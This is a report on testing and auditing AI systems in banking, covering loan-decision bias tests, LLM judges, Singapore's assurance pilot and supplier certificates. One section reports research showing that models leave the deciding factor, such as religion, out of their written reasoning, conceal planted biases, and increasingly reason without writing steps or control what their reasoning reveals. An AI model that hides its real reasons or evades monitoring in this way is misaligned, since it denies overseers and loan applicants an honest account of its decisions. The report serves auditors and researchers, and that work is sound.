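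Access to a model's internals can reveal a risk that these tests miss. Tripathy and Buckmann found that Gemma 3 internally represented the racial association of a name, even though its decisions were even-handed. When they multiplied that signal and added it back partway through the calculation, the model reversed nearly all of its approvals for white names. The same procedure with two names from one racial group had much less effect. They multiplied the signal by up to 40, so the result shows that the model could use the information, not that it does so in normal operation. That possibility is a good reason to repeat the matched test whenever a bank changes its prompt.

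### Do the written reasons mention what changed the decision?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A bank could easily file that text as the reason for refusing a loan. But the text is the model's own account and is not guaranteed to be complete, whereas the explanation tools that FinRegLab tested calculate each input's effect from outside the model.

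Experimenters test explanation faithfulness by changing one factor, finding the cases where the decision flips, and checking whether the reasoning cites that factor. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the process:

1. A language model reads 30 sample files and proposes factors that might affect decisions, such as religion or tone.
2. It writes two versions of each file, one that emphasises the factor and one that removes it. A second check discards factors whose versions differ in other ways.
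3. The model under test decides on both versions and writes its reasoning.
4. McNemar's test shows whether the flipped decisions lean one way, with a correction for the number of factors.
5. Another model reads the reasoning in the flipped pairs. The team flags the factor if the reasoning cites it in no more than 30 percent of them.

On loans, the team flagged these factors:

| Applicants with higher approval rates | Models (of seven) | Difference in approvals |
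|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 points |
| Racial or ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 points |
| Religious minorities | 1 | 3.7 points |
| People proficient in English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 points |
| People who wrote formally | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 points |

In one pair of matched applications, one sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The stated reason for the refusal was that the applicant's debts were too high for the income, while the stated reason for the approval was that good credit outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation mentioned religion, and either would look reasonable in a loan file.

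When two applications differed in religion and received different decisions, Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning cited religion only 12.4 percent of the time. Not all the remaining pairs show an omission, because some decisions flip by chance rather than because of religion. The study's p-value implies roughly 350 flipped pairs, about 220 in one direction and 130 in the other. If chance flips are equally common in both directions, religion must account for at least 90 of the 350. The reasoning cited religion in about 43 pairs. Even if all 43 were among those 90, the model would have left out the deciding factor about half the time.

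The team tested its method by planting biases in a model. The method found 34 of the 40 biases that the model was instructed to conceal, and correctly set aside all 40 that the model stated openly. The software that checked whether the model mentioned a bias agreed with human readers 84 percent of the time, and in most of its errors it found a mention where people saw none.

The method detects when a model fails to mention a factor, but not when it falsely denies that the factor mattered. If a model writes that it noted an applicant's ethnicity but considered it irrelevant, that counts as a mention, even if ethnicity changed the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote such remarks. For one race-related factor, it mentioned race in 67.5 percent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. An auditor who reads such a remark can at least see what to test next.

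A model can also give different groups different reasons even when it refuses them at similar rates. Agarwal and colleagues had their models choose from the nine standard reasons that lenders report for refusing a mortgage. They looked only at applicants whom a model had refused in both versions of the application. Mistral 7B refused people at nearly the same rate whichever neighbourhood the application listed. When it listed a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, the model gave the reason "other" in 51.3 percent of refusals, against 7.7 percent when the same people's applications listed a white neighbourhood. An applicant can't correct or dispute "other", and US rules require specific reasons.

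A version of Llama tuned for finance cited credit history in 52.6 percent of refusals when the file listed a Black neighbourhood in Georgia, and in 45.9 percent when it listed a white one. None of the files contained any credit history. The model may have inferred poor credit from the neighbourhood, in which case the stated reason contributed to the refusal but omitted the basis for the inference. It may also have added the reason afterwards. Either way, the bank has nothing in the file to support the reason.

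### How informative is visible reasoning in late 2026?

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned early that this source of evidence was fragile and listed ways training could damage it. For example, if a developer rewards a model for answers that look good, the reasoning may also drift towards what looks good.

Written reasoning is less informative when a model can solve a problem without writing down the steps, or can control what the steps reveal. Earlier research by OpenAI was reassuring about the second ability. It found that models were surprisingly poor at controlling their reasoning and got worse at it with more training after the initial stage.

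More recent findings are less reassuring. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) report that models reason better without written steps as they get better at predicting text in their initial training, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The team calls reasoning without written steps and control over written reasoning imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

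The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion after testing models before their release, and summarised its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that many of the properties oversight relies on are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

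Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when the institute told them to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures on how often models omit content from their reasoning in ordinary use.

Maths problems are a poor guide to lending, but the comparison suggests that, for a simple loan, a model can probably weigh a dozen facts about an applicant without writing anything down, and that this may have been true for some time. The written reasoning is most likely to reflect the real decision when the model needs it to reach one, for example to add up irregular income across 200 pages of bank statements. For a short file, the text could just as well justify a decision the model would have reached anyway. A loan rationale is also usually far shorter than the length at which models have difficulty keeping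 something out of the text.

### What an auditor may infer from a clean rationale

Incomplete reasoning can still expose mistakes. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than looking at its actions and outputs alone. In lending, a reviewer can catch a rationale that gives an income of $48,000 when the payslips show $84,000, or that cites a credit history the file doesn't contain. These checks require only the file and work even if the rationale is incomplete.

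A rationale that cites the applicant's neighbourhood is a strong reason to investigate, but one that doesn't is only weak evidence that the neighbourhood played no part. Suppose the neighbourhood influenced 100 of 1,000 refusals, and the rationales mention it in 12 percent of those cases. A reviewer who reads all 1,000 will find 12 mentions, enough to start an investigation. But the neighbourhood also influenced 88 of the 988 refusals whose rationales don't mention it. If a rationale doesn't mention the neighbourhood, the chance that it influenced that refusal falls only from 10 percent to 8.9 percent.

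A large number of clean rationales can support a stronger conclusion if the auditor knows how often the model mentions a factor that influenced its decision. If none of 1,000 refusals mentions the neighbourhood, the true share that would mention it is probably below 0.3 percent. If the model mentions the neighbourhood in about one of every eight refusals it influences, then the neighbourhood affected at most about 2.5 percent of refusals. The one-in-eight rate has to come from an experiment on the same model, prompt and factor. Arcuschin and colleagues' results show how much this rate varies between models.

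To check a single disputed refusal, the auditor can run the matched test on the applicant's own file. Suppose the bank reruns the file 20 times as it stands and 20 times with a different neighbourhood, using the model version that made the decision. If the model refuses 18 times with the real neighbourhood and 6 times with the other, a rationale that mentions only debt is incomplete. If it refuses 18 times in both cases, the neighbourhood probably made no large difference to this applicant. The auditor would still have to repeat the test for the applicant's name, age and writing style.

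## Outside testers at banks: Singapore's assurance pilot and what followed

Most language models in banks do more routine work than deciding on loans. For example, they summarise a company's accounts for an employee or draft an email to a client. For these tasks, a tester mainly needs to check source faithfulness, which means whether the documents support the text.

In February 2025 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, in which outside firms tested generative AI applications. The ground rules in the Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* required each application to be in use or intended for use. The tester could not be the organisation that built or deployed the application, and had to test all of it, not just the language model inside it. The pilot covered only technical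 tests, not audits of the firms' procedures.

The pilot paired 17 organisations with 16 testing firms. According to the AI Verify Foundation, 16 of the 17 applications were already live, though seven were in a trial version or open only to a limited group. Five of the applications came from finance.

### Five financial applications

UOB, a Singapore bank, has an internal chatbot that answers employees' questions about companies from their published reports. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the reports for relevant passages and a language model (here Meta's Llama 3.1) writes an answer from them. The AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI Chatbot* (2025) describes how the consultancy PwC tested it. UOB kept its real prompts and expert-checked answers confidential, so PwC wrote similar questions about ten companies, worked out the answers itself and had the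 bank review them. The testers pasted the prompts by hand into a separate copy of the chatbot because the bank did not want to disrupt other systems. PwC spent about 520 hours on the test and UOB about 80. The case study describes the measured performance as only a proxy for that of the deployed tool.

PwC and UOB chose to test the chatbot's accuracy, completeness and robustness. They left out bias, partly because employees review the chatbot's answers before using them. But PwC didn't measure how often those employees catch mistakes, so the decision to leave out bias depended partly on an untested control.

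Standard Chartered shared more material with PwC. The bank's tool drafts emails to wealthy clients using client data and the bank's market views, and a relationship manager reviews them. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025), the bank shared the tool's standing instructions and 20 invented client profiles, with two drafts for each. PwC turned the instructions into a checklist, covering points such as whether a draft contained promissory words, and had a second language model apply it. This can show whether the tool follows its instructions, but not whether the instructions are right, because the checklist would omit any misleading phrase the bank forgot to ban.

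Tookitaki sells software that banks use to detect money laundering. Its assistant, FinMate, summarises alerts and answers investigators' questions. The testing firm Resaro could send it queries automatically, extract records from its database and trace its steps in the logs, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025). Resaro had no real client data, so it used invented alerts. It tested 400 summaries, including 100 in Mandarin and 100 from records with deliberate faults such as negative ages. It also sent FinMate 300 questions, including requests for forbidden help such as tips for closing alerts automatically.

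Because the alerts were invented, Resaro knew the key facts in each one. Suppose an alert contains ten key facts and the summary states nine, of which eight are correct. The summary's precision is 8 out of 9, or 89 percent, and its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80 percent. A tester needs both figures, because a summary that states one correct fact and leaves out the other nine has perfect precision.

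Unique's investment research assistant helps bank staff find stocks and explain recommendations to clients. QuantPi tested it on about 100 anonymised real samples and 100 altered versions, for example with typing errors. The AI Verify Foundation's *Investment Research Assistant* (2025) reports that the results had low statistical significance. If 90 of the 100 original answers had been faithful, the margin of error would have been about 6 percentage points. The altered copies help to test robustness, but they don't give the same information as 100 new questions would. The firms also lacked data on attributes such as ethnicity that a proper bias test would need. QuantPi could not test every component, partly because Unique wanted to protect its intellectual property.

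The fifth firm, an unnamed wealth manager, let LatticeFlow AI install its testing software in an offline copy of the firm's systems. LatticeFlow had more than query access because it could see the probabilities that the model assigned to its answers. It used them to look for cases where the model was over 90 percent confident but often wrong. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Investment Insights For Relationship Managers* (2025), privacy rules kept the firm's real prompts and documents out of the test. LatticeFlow tested for bias with public question sets, which measure the underlying model and do not directly reflect how the firm uses it. Many such sets had serious flaws that the team had to fix first.

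None of the five case studies contains a score. PwC's findings on Standard Chartered's tool are confidential, and the bank did not publish how often its human experts agreed with the second language model. Unique's *AI Verify Foundation* case study reports that the tests showed where poor search results led to poor answers, and that the company changed its search and prompts in response. This is useful evidence that testing improved the product, but it comes from the seller. Another bank can copy the methods but can't learn from the pilot how often any of these tools produced an unfaithful answer.

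### After the pilot

In July 2025, IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* reports that the programme had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026. In one, the testing firm Vulcan tested an internal chatbot from Kasikorn Business Technology Group in Thai, English, a mix of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. The recap lists what the testers examined but gives no scores.

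The pilot also contributed to a voluntary testing guide. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* describes an early version that covered invented content, undesirable content, data leaks and attacks by malicious users, but not unfair treatment. The foundation planned to start accrediting testing firms by the third quarter of 2026, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). Accreditation could help a bank find a competent tester, but the bank would still decide whether the tester sees its real prompts.

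Separately, Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions in November 2025. They cover oversight, risk management, controls over a system's life cycle, and staff capabilities (Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025) reproduces the announcement). A consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms then helped MAS write a toolkit for managing AI risk, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026).

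MAS issued the guidelines on 7 October 2026. They cover generative AI, which the US agencies left out of SR 26-2. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives October 2027 as the start date for the parts on oversight and risk management systems, and October 2028 for those on life-cycle controls and capabilities, which are the closest to testing.

Unique's product also went through a second outside test. LatticeFlow AI's *Investment Insights Agent* (2026) assessed one named version against guidance from FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator. The testers used only the connections available to any customer, but these gave them the agent's answers, the references behind each answer, and the documents the agent searches. LatticeFlow rated the product "comply" on all four risks, including inadequate testing and lack of explainability. By its definition, "comply"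 means that the product enables a bank to comply, and it left performance thresholds to each bank. A bank therefore can't learn from the rating alone how many wrong answers LatticeFlow would consider too many.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs a programme called AI Live Testing, which lets firms test AI under real conditions with the FCA's oversight. The testing firm Advai is the programme's technical partner, according to QA Financial's *NatWest CIO Scott Marcar signals AI testing shift as resilience stakes rise*. FF News reports that the second group of participants has eight firms, including Barclays and Experian, and that the programme's uses include credit scoring and detecting money laundering. Whether the FCA has published any test results is unconfirmed.

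Live tests address a gap because some failures appear only in live, connected systems. In April 2026 the Alan Turing Institute and the FCA brought together more than 30 people from banks, insurers, regulators and universities. Goel reports in *Evaluating Emerging AI Systems in Financial Services* that the participants considered these failures the most underestimated risk, and that they expected firms, regulators and academics to disagree most about how much evidence is enough.

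### Checking an answer claim by claim

To test source faithfulness, LatticeFlow and others split an answer into claims, each of which is either true or false. One of LatticeFlow's examples compares two companies' return on equity, a measure of profit. The answer contains three claims:

1. Microsoft's return on equity is 38.8 percent.
2. ABB's return on equity is 28.6 percent.
3. Microsoft's is higher than ABB's.

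A person or a second language model, called a judge, then checks whether the source documents support each claim. The third claim may not appear in any document, but LatticeFlow would count it as supported because it follows from the other two. The judge therefore has to make inferences from the documents as well as search them.

The tester can also find omissions by checking whether the AI's answer contains the claims in a correct reference answer. For example, an answer that gives only Microsoft's figure is faithful but incomplete.

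The results also depend on which source testers check the answers against. QuantPi compared Unique's answers with the passages that the search software had retrieved, while PwC compared UOB's with the original reports. Suppose an employee asks about 2024 and the software retrieves a passage from the 2023 report. An answer that repeats the 2023 figure passes QuantPi's test because it matches the passage. PwC's test could catch the mistake by comparing the answer with the right report. But PwC's software also had to search the report for relevant passages, and it labelled a claim a hallucination if it found none, so a failed search could make it mislabel a correct claim.

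Some of the pilot's other measures, such as cosine similarity, are weaker evidence of faithfulness. Cosine similarity turns two texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculates how closely the lists point in the same direction. "Revenue rose 4 percent" and "revenue fell 4 percent" can score as very similar because they share a topic and most of their words. PwC also used cosine similarity to compare repeated answers to the same question, but a chatbot that makes the same mistake every time would score very high.

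A vendor could advertise 98 percent faithfulness, scored claim by claim, even if many of its system's answers needed a correction. If 2 percent of claims are unsupported and each answer contains ten independent claims, about 18 percent of answers contain at least one unsupported claim.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Using a language model as the judge is cheap and fast, but the judge makes mistakes too. Suppose 10 percent of a chatbot's answers are unfaithful. The judge catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the faithful ones. For 1,000 answers, the results are:

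| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Faithful answers | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 125 answers, or 12.5 percent, but 45 of those flags (36 percent) are false. A report that gave 12.5 percent as the error rate would overstate the true rate by a quarter.

The flags are a mixture of caught errors and false alarms. If r is the true error rate, then:

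0.125 = 0.80 × r + 0.05 × (1 − r)

Solving for r gives:

r = (0.125 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.10

This recovers the true 10 percent for the chatbot as a whole, but it doesn't show which of the 125 flags are false.

The correction works only if the tester knows the judge's error rates. Without them, a flag rate of 12.5 percent is compatible with any true rate of unfaithful answers from zero to 100 percent. All the answers could be faithful, with the judge wrongly flagging one in eight, or all could be unfaithful, with the judge missing seven in eight.

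Testers usually estimate the judge's error rates by having experts label some answers, but a small sample isn't enough. If experts read 100 random answers, they will find only about ten unfaithful ones. If the judge caught eight of those ten, its true catch rate could be from about 44 to 97 percent. Even with the false alarm rate fixed at 5 percent, the corrected estimate of the chatbot's error rate could range from 8 to 19 percent.

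The false alarm rate matters even more when most answers are faithful. If 12.5 percent of answers were still flagged, a false alarm rate of 2 percent instead of 5 would imply a true error rate of 13.5 percent, and a false alarm rate of 10 percent would imply 3.6 percent.

Publishing the judge's overall rate of agreement with human experts, as a bank might, would not solve this problem. The judge in the table agrees with a perfect expert on 935 of 1,000 answers, or 93.5 percent, but a useless judge that passed everything would agree on 90 percent. The tester needs to report separately how many bad answers the judge caught and how many good ones it flagged.

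A better use of the experts is to have them check some answers that the judge flagged and some that it passed. Suppose the judge has scored 10,000 answers, and experts read 100 of the flagged ones and 200 of the others. They would expect to find about 64 unfaithful answers in the first group and four or five in the second. Weighting each group by its share of the 10,000 answers recovers the 10 percent rate, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points, compared with about 3.4 points if the experts had read 300 answers at random. This method also doesn't rely on error rates for the judge taken from another system or an older test.

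All of this assumes the experts are right. Goel reports that workshop participants questioned whether human judgement is a gold standard, because people often disagree unless they have detailed rules. Some thought a language model following the same rules might be easier to audit. The bank can have two experts label the same 50 answers separately. If they disagree on six, that is more than the number of errors the bank would expect in all 50, so it should clarify the rules before correcting anything.

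### When the judge and the chatbot share a model

A judge may miss an error for the same reason that the chatbot made it. If both use models from the same family, they were probably trained on similar data and may misread the same kind of table. Language models also tend to rate text like their own more highly.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales. "Party" covers who controls and pays the auditor. "Substrate" covers the technical components that the auditor's AI shares with the system it checks, such as the model, tools and hosting. "Evidence" covers who could have altered the records.

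| Grade | Party | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model and tools | The system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Different version, some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited firm pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records that reveal later changes |
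| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays | No shared AI components | Records that also protect against fabrication at the source |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An outside firm hired by a bank gets a 2 for party, but if it judges the bank's chatbot with the same model and tools, the audit gets a 0 overall. If nobody discloses which models are involved, the substrate grade can't exceed 1. UOB's case study names the chatbot's model but not the model PwC used as a judge, so a reader would have to cap the substrate grade at 1.

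The Standard Chartered test has a different problem on the evidence scale. The bank's own staff supplied the drafts that PwC examined. Nothing suggests that they left out bad drafts, but PwC's judge could not have detected the omission.

Adding more judges doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite earlier research in which nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent votes. The calculation is the same as for correlated loan defaults. With a correlation of 0.44 between judges, nine count as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about 2.

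The proposal also includes a mathematical model of how many errors different audits would catch. In its worst case, an outside firm using the system's own model family finds and reports 8.9 percent of the faults that the system missed, compared with 51.6 percent for an internal team with different technology and protected records. Ghanem and Al-Bander based these figures on assumed numbers, not on real audits. The figures illustrate why hiring an outside firm may achieve little if it uses a model from the same family. The lowest-grade rule can also mislead, since the internal team gets only a 1 overall but does better in the mathematical model than an audit with a 2 on every scale.

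Shared mistakes can also spoil the correction for the judge's errors. Suppose the judge catches 80 percent of the mistakes a tester plants by hand but only 40 percent of the chatbot's natural mistakes, because the two models share blind spots. If 10 percent of answers are unfaithful, the judge now flags 8.5 percent of all answers. A correction that still assumes the 80 percent catch rate gives an error rate of 4.7 percent, less than half the true figure. The tester should therefore measure the judge on the chatbot's real mistakes, and have experts look for them without seeing the judge's verdicts.

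Fixed rules can replace the judge for some claims. For FinMate, Resaro used a language model to extract facts from the summaries, then rules to compare values such as amounts and dates with the answer key. These rules don't share a language model's blind spots, but they can't check a figure that the extraction step missed.

The workshop's panel of current and former heads of model risk thought model judges might work for tasks such as summarisation but were much less suitable for agents, where the tester has to assess decisions and logic. For example, an agent might summarise a payment request correctly and then pay the wrong supplier.

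### Screening every answer

Banks also run automatic checks, often called guardrails, on systems in use. UOB's application rejects documents that are in the wrong format or contain sensitive information before the chatbot can use them, and Standard Chartered's tool masks personal details. Rules like these suit problems with a recognisable form, such as an account number. A judge model can also screen each answer for unsupported claims before an employee sees it. But in live use it has no reference answer to compare against, so it will usually miss omissions, such as a lawsuit left out of an otherwise correct summary.

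Computing costs are small. The FinMate case study lists market prices of $0.18 per million tokens of input and $0.40 per million of output. At those prices, checking an answer against 5,000 tokens of source text and writing a 500-token verdict costs about a tenth of a cent, or $11 for 10,000 answers. The judge from the earlier example would flag 1,250 of those answers. At three minutes per flag, a person would need more than 62 hours to review them. About 450 of the flags would be false, and 200 unfaithful answers would go unflagged.

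As the chatbot improves, a larger share of the judge's flags are false. If only 1 percent of the chatbot's answers were unfaithful, the same judge would flag 575 of 10,000 answers, and 495 of those flags, or 86 percent, would be false. Reviewers who see about six false alarms for every real error may start approving everything. The bank could make the judge less sensitive, but the judge would then miss more errors.

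The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Reflections, Insights and Readiness for 2026* warns against copying guardrails from one application to another, so a bank can't simply buy guardrails that worked elsewhere. Singapore's bank association published a handbook on the subject in March 2026, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*.

The screen therefore needs its own validation, but Unique and QuantPi listed the effect of adding a guardrail as a question for later. Workshop participants thought one of the hardest questions to answer credibly was whether monitoring can detect harmful failures in time. A validator can have experts read a random sample of the answers the screen passed each month, since the bank's staff already see the ones it flagged. The validator can also add a few known errors to the review queue and count how many the reviewers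 catch. An internal auditor can check the logs to see whether anyone switched the screen off or changed its threshold.

### Building in a trail to the source

A bank can also design the application so that readers can trace each statement to its source. The wealth manager in the pilot linked its tool's answers to their source documents and added information about those documents, including whether they were still valid. Employees could then check an answer without searching the whole collection.

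Lunyakin (2026), in *Auditable by Construction*, goes further by organising the source material as a network of linked facts. The software links each piece of evidence to its page, filing and company, and records why it selected that evidence. It can also exclude evidence from companies other than the one in the question.

Lunyakin compared this design with keyword search and other methods on 145 questions about company filings. Keyword search was just as accurate, and every method that retrieved evidence got only 10 to 12 percent of the questions right. The linked design did better on citations, with an F1 score of 0.515 against about 0.463 for keyword search. None of the 426 pieces of evidence it selected came from the wrong company, compared with 16.8 and 20.2 percent of the evidence selected by the two text-search methods.

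The company filter is the more persuasive result, because a reviewer reading about the wrong company may not notice. The improvement in citations is modest and comes from one test by the design's own author. The accuracy figures also show that a system can cite a real page and still misread the number on it, so someone has to compare the claim with the page.

A trail makes that comparison faster for people, judge models and outside testers. Resaro concluded from the FinMate test that developers must plan for tracing and detailed logs when they first design a system. A bank that buys its system has to ask for them before it signs the contract. The workshop panel warned that if only the vendor can see the steps an AI agent took, the bank may be limited to testing inputs and outputs.

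## Certificates, self-assessments and audits of AI suppliers

Before a bank tests an AI system it wants to buy, the supplier may send a certificate, a declaration that the product complies with the law, or an announcement of an outside validation. The supplier writes the declaration itself, and the certificate may not cover the product, though all three can look like independent evidence.

### Turning "this model is fair" into a claim someone can check

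An auditor needs criteria, the standards for judging the evidence. The statement "This model is fair" includes no criteria. The supplier of a credit model could instead claim, "From January to June 2026, version 4 had an adverse impact ratio of at least 0.90 for Black, Hispanic and female applicants." An auditor could determine whether that claim is true using the decision records and an agreed way of estimating race.

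The auditor also has to state a level of assurance. Limited assurance takes less work, and the auditor typically concludes only that they found nothing to suggest the claim was wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to conclude that the claim is right, although they could still be mistaken. Here, an auditor might give limited assurance after questioning the supplier's staff and recalculating the ratio from their summary tables. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would probably have to check the logs to see which decisions the supplier counted and which version of the system made them.

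Many auditors check controls instead of results, and a control can exist without working. Suppose the supplier promises to calculate the ratio every month. In June, an auditor finds a written procedure and a report for May, so the control exists. At the end of the year, another auditor finds only nine of the twelve reports, so the control did not work throughout the period. Even twelve punctual reports would show only that the control worked. The model could still have missed its fairness target, for example with a ratio of 0.80 every month.

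### An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews that an organisation uses to manage its AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) reproduces the text unchanged. Each organisation sets its own AI objectives and can apply the standard to only part of its business, so a supplier could include the team that builds its fraud software and leave out the team that builds its credit model.

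National accreditation bodies approve the certifiers that audit AI suppliers. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements for certifiers to an older general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO, 2025). ANAB, the US accreditation body, says it has adopted the new standard (*ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*). UKAS, its British counterpart, says it has finished a pilot programme and is accepting applications from certifiers (*Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*). BSI (2026), a large certifier, announced in March that it was the first to hold accreditation from the US, British and Dutch bodies.

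The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, NABCB, reproduces the rules for certifiers. Certifiers may not advise their clients on AI management or risk management, or carry out their clients' internal audits. Each auditor must have worked full-time in IT or data protection for at least four years, and with AI systems for at least one.

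The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the design of the management system. In stage 2, they check whether it works and whether staff follow the supplier's own policies. They return at least once a year, and the supplier needs a new certificate after three years.

Auditors rely on samples gathered through interviews, observation and records. They may use other methods, but the rules don't specifically require them to run the supplier's model. If the supplier withholds source code or raw data, the certifier must decide whether it can still do an adequate audit.

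Sampling can easily miss a problem. Suppose a supplier's policy requires a fairness test for each of its 40 models, and staff skipped the test for four of them. An auditor who picks five models at random has a 57 percent chance of missing all four. The supplier can also get its certificate with known minor failures, as long as the certifier accepts a plan to fix them.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard for auditing whether management processes exist. Auditors must also judge whether the processes are effective, meaning that the organisation did what it planned and got the results it planned. A supplier whose objective is to test every model could therefore meet that objective even if its records show an adverse impact ratio of 0.80.

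The certifier ERM CVS tells customers in *ISO 42001 Certification Artificial Intelligence Management System* that a certificate does not guarantee specific performance outcomes. It does regard the certificate as evidence that the organisation assesses and controls risks such as bias. The rules that NABCB reproduces require a certificate to include a statement that it does not authorise the supplier to label its products.

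A certificate is therefore very weak evidence that a particular model is fair, but a bank can use it to ask the supplier better questions. The certifier must confirm on request whether a certificate is valid and what it covers. If the scope includes the team that built the credit model, the bank can ask for the fairness tests that the supplier's own policy requires. A certified supplier that can't produce them has a problem with its management system as well as its model.

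### A self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if its purpose is to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores. It makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, and a model that scores only companies falls outside this category. The high-risk list also includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals' life and health insurance.

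The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts its name on it, must carry out a conformity assessment before selling the system or putting it into use. For a credit model, the provider does this assessment itself. It checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. A bank that builds a credit model for its own use is the provider, so it must assess its own model.

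EU lawmakers decided that, at least at first, systems like these would generally not need outside assessors, with an exception for some biometric systems. They explained in the Act's preamble that professional certifiers' experience was in product safety and that the risks here were different.

The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years and the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The documentation must describe the training data, how accuracy and potentially discriminatory impacts were measured, and the tests, and it must include dated and signed test reports. After a substantial change to the system, the provider must repeat the assessment. Authorities can demand the documentation, but the bank that buys the system is entitled to the instructions for use and may never see the test reports.

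These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act with a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the duties for credit scoring and other uses on the same list now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The original Act exempted systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore use an older credit model for years without receiving a declaration for it.

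The Act requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps against them. But it sets no minimum adverse impact ratio, so two providers could sign the same declaration with ratios of 0.95 and 0.75. The declaration is still better evidence than advertising, because a provider that signs a false one risks a fine and must keep a file that could show the declaration is false.

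The amendments may also make that file more informative. Orrick reports that they extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. A provider that can use applicants' actual ethnicity doesn't have to estimate it from names and addresses the way Upstart did.

### A validation that a vendor announces

ThetaRay, which sells software for detecting money laundering, announced in an October 2025 press release that the accounting and advisory firm Kaufman Rossin had validated two of its products, one that monitors transactions and one that screens customers against US sanctions lists. A Kaufman Rossin executive said the review had confirmed that the products met "rigorous expectations for accuracy, transparency, and governance".

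ThetaRay told banks that they could cite the validation to regulators and auditors and approve the software faster. But in the announcement it gave no accuracy figures, test data or criteria, and did not say who had paid for the review. A bank can't tell from this how many suspicious payments the software missed, or whose payments Kaufman Rossin used.

The second question matters because the same software can perform very differently at two banks. Suppose a monitoring tool catches 90 percent of suspicious transactions and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of innocent ones. At a bank where 1,000 in a million transactions are suspicious, it raises about 5,900 alerts, of which 15 percent are correct. At a bank where only 100 in a million are suspicious, it raises about 5,100 alerts, of which fewer than 2 percent are correct.

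A fairness test for this kind of software could compare how often it wrongly flags payments from different groups of customers. If it wrongly flagged 2 percent of payments from migrants sending money home but 0.5 percent of most other people's, the migrants would face needless delays and questions four times as often. ThetaRay's announcement doesn't mention fairness, so a bank has no basis for citing the validation as evidence of it. The bank could ask for the full report, but under SR 26-2 it would also be expected to understand the product's design and data for itself.

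Deloitte's *Enhanced due diligence processes for third-party models* describes a review ordered by the buyer, a financial firm whose risk committee hired Deloitte before approving a partnership with a company that had built a machine-learning model. The reviewers examined the company's data, its development process, and how it ran the model and produced outputs. They reported their findings to the committee in time to affect its decision.

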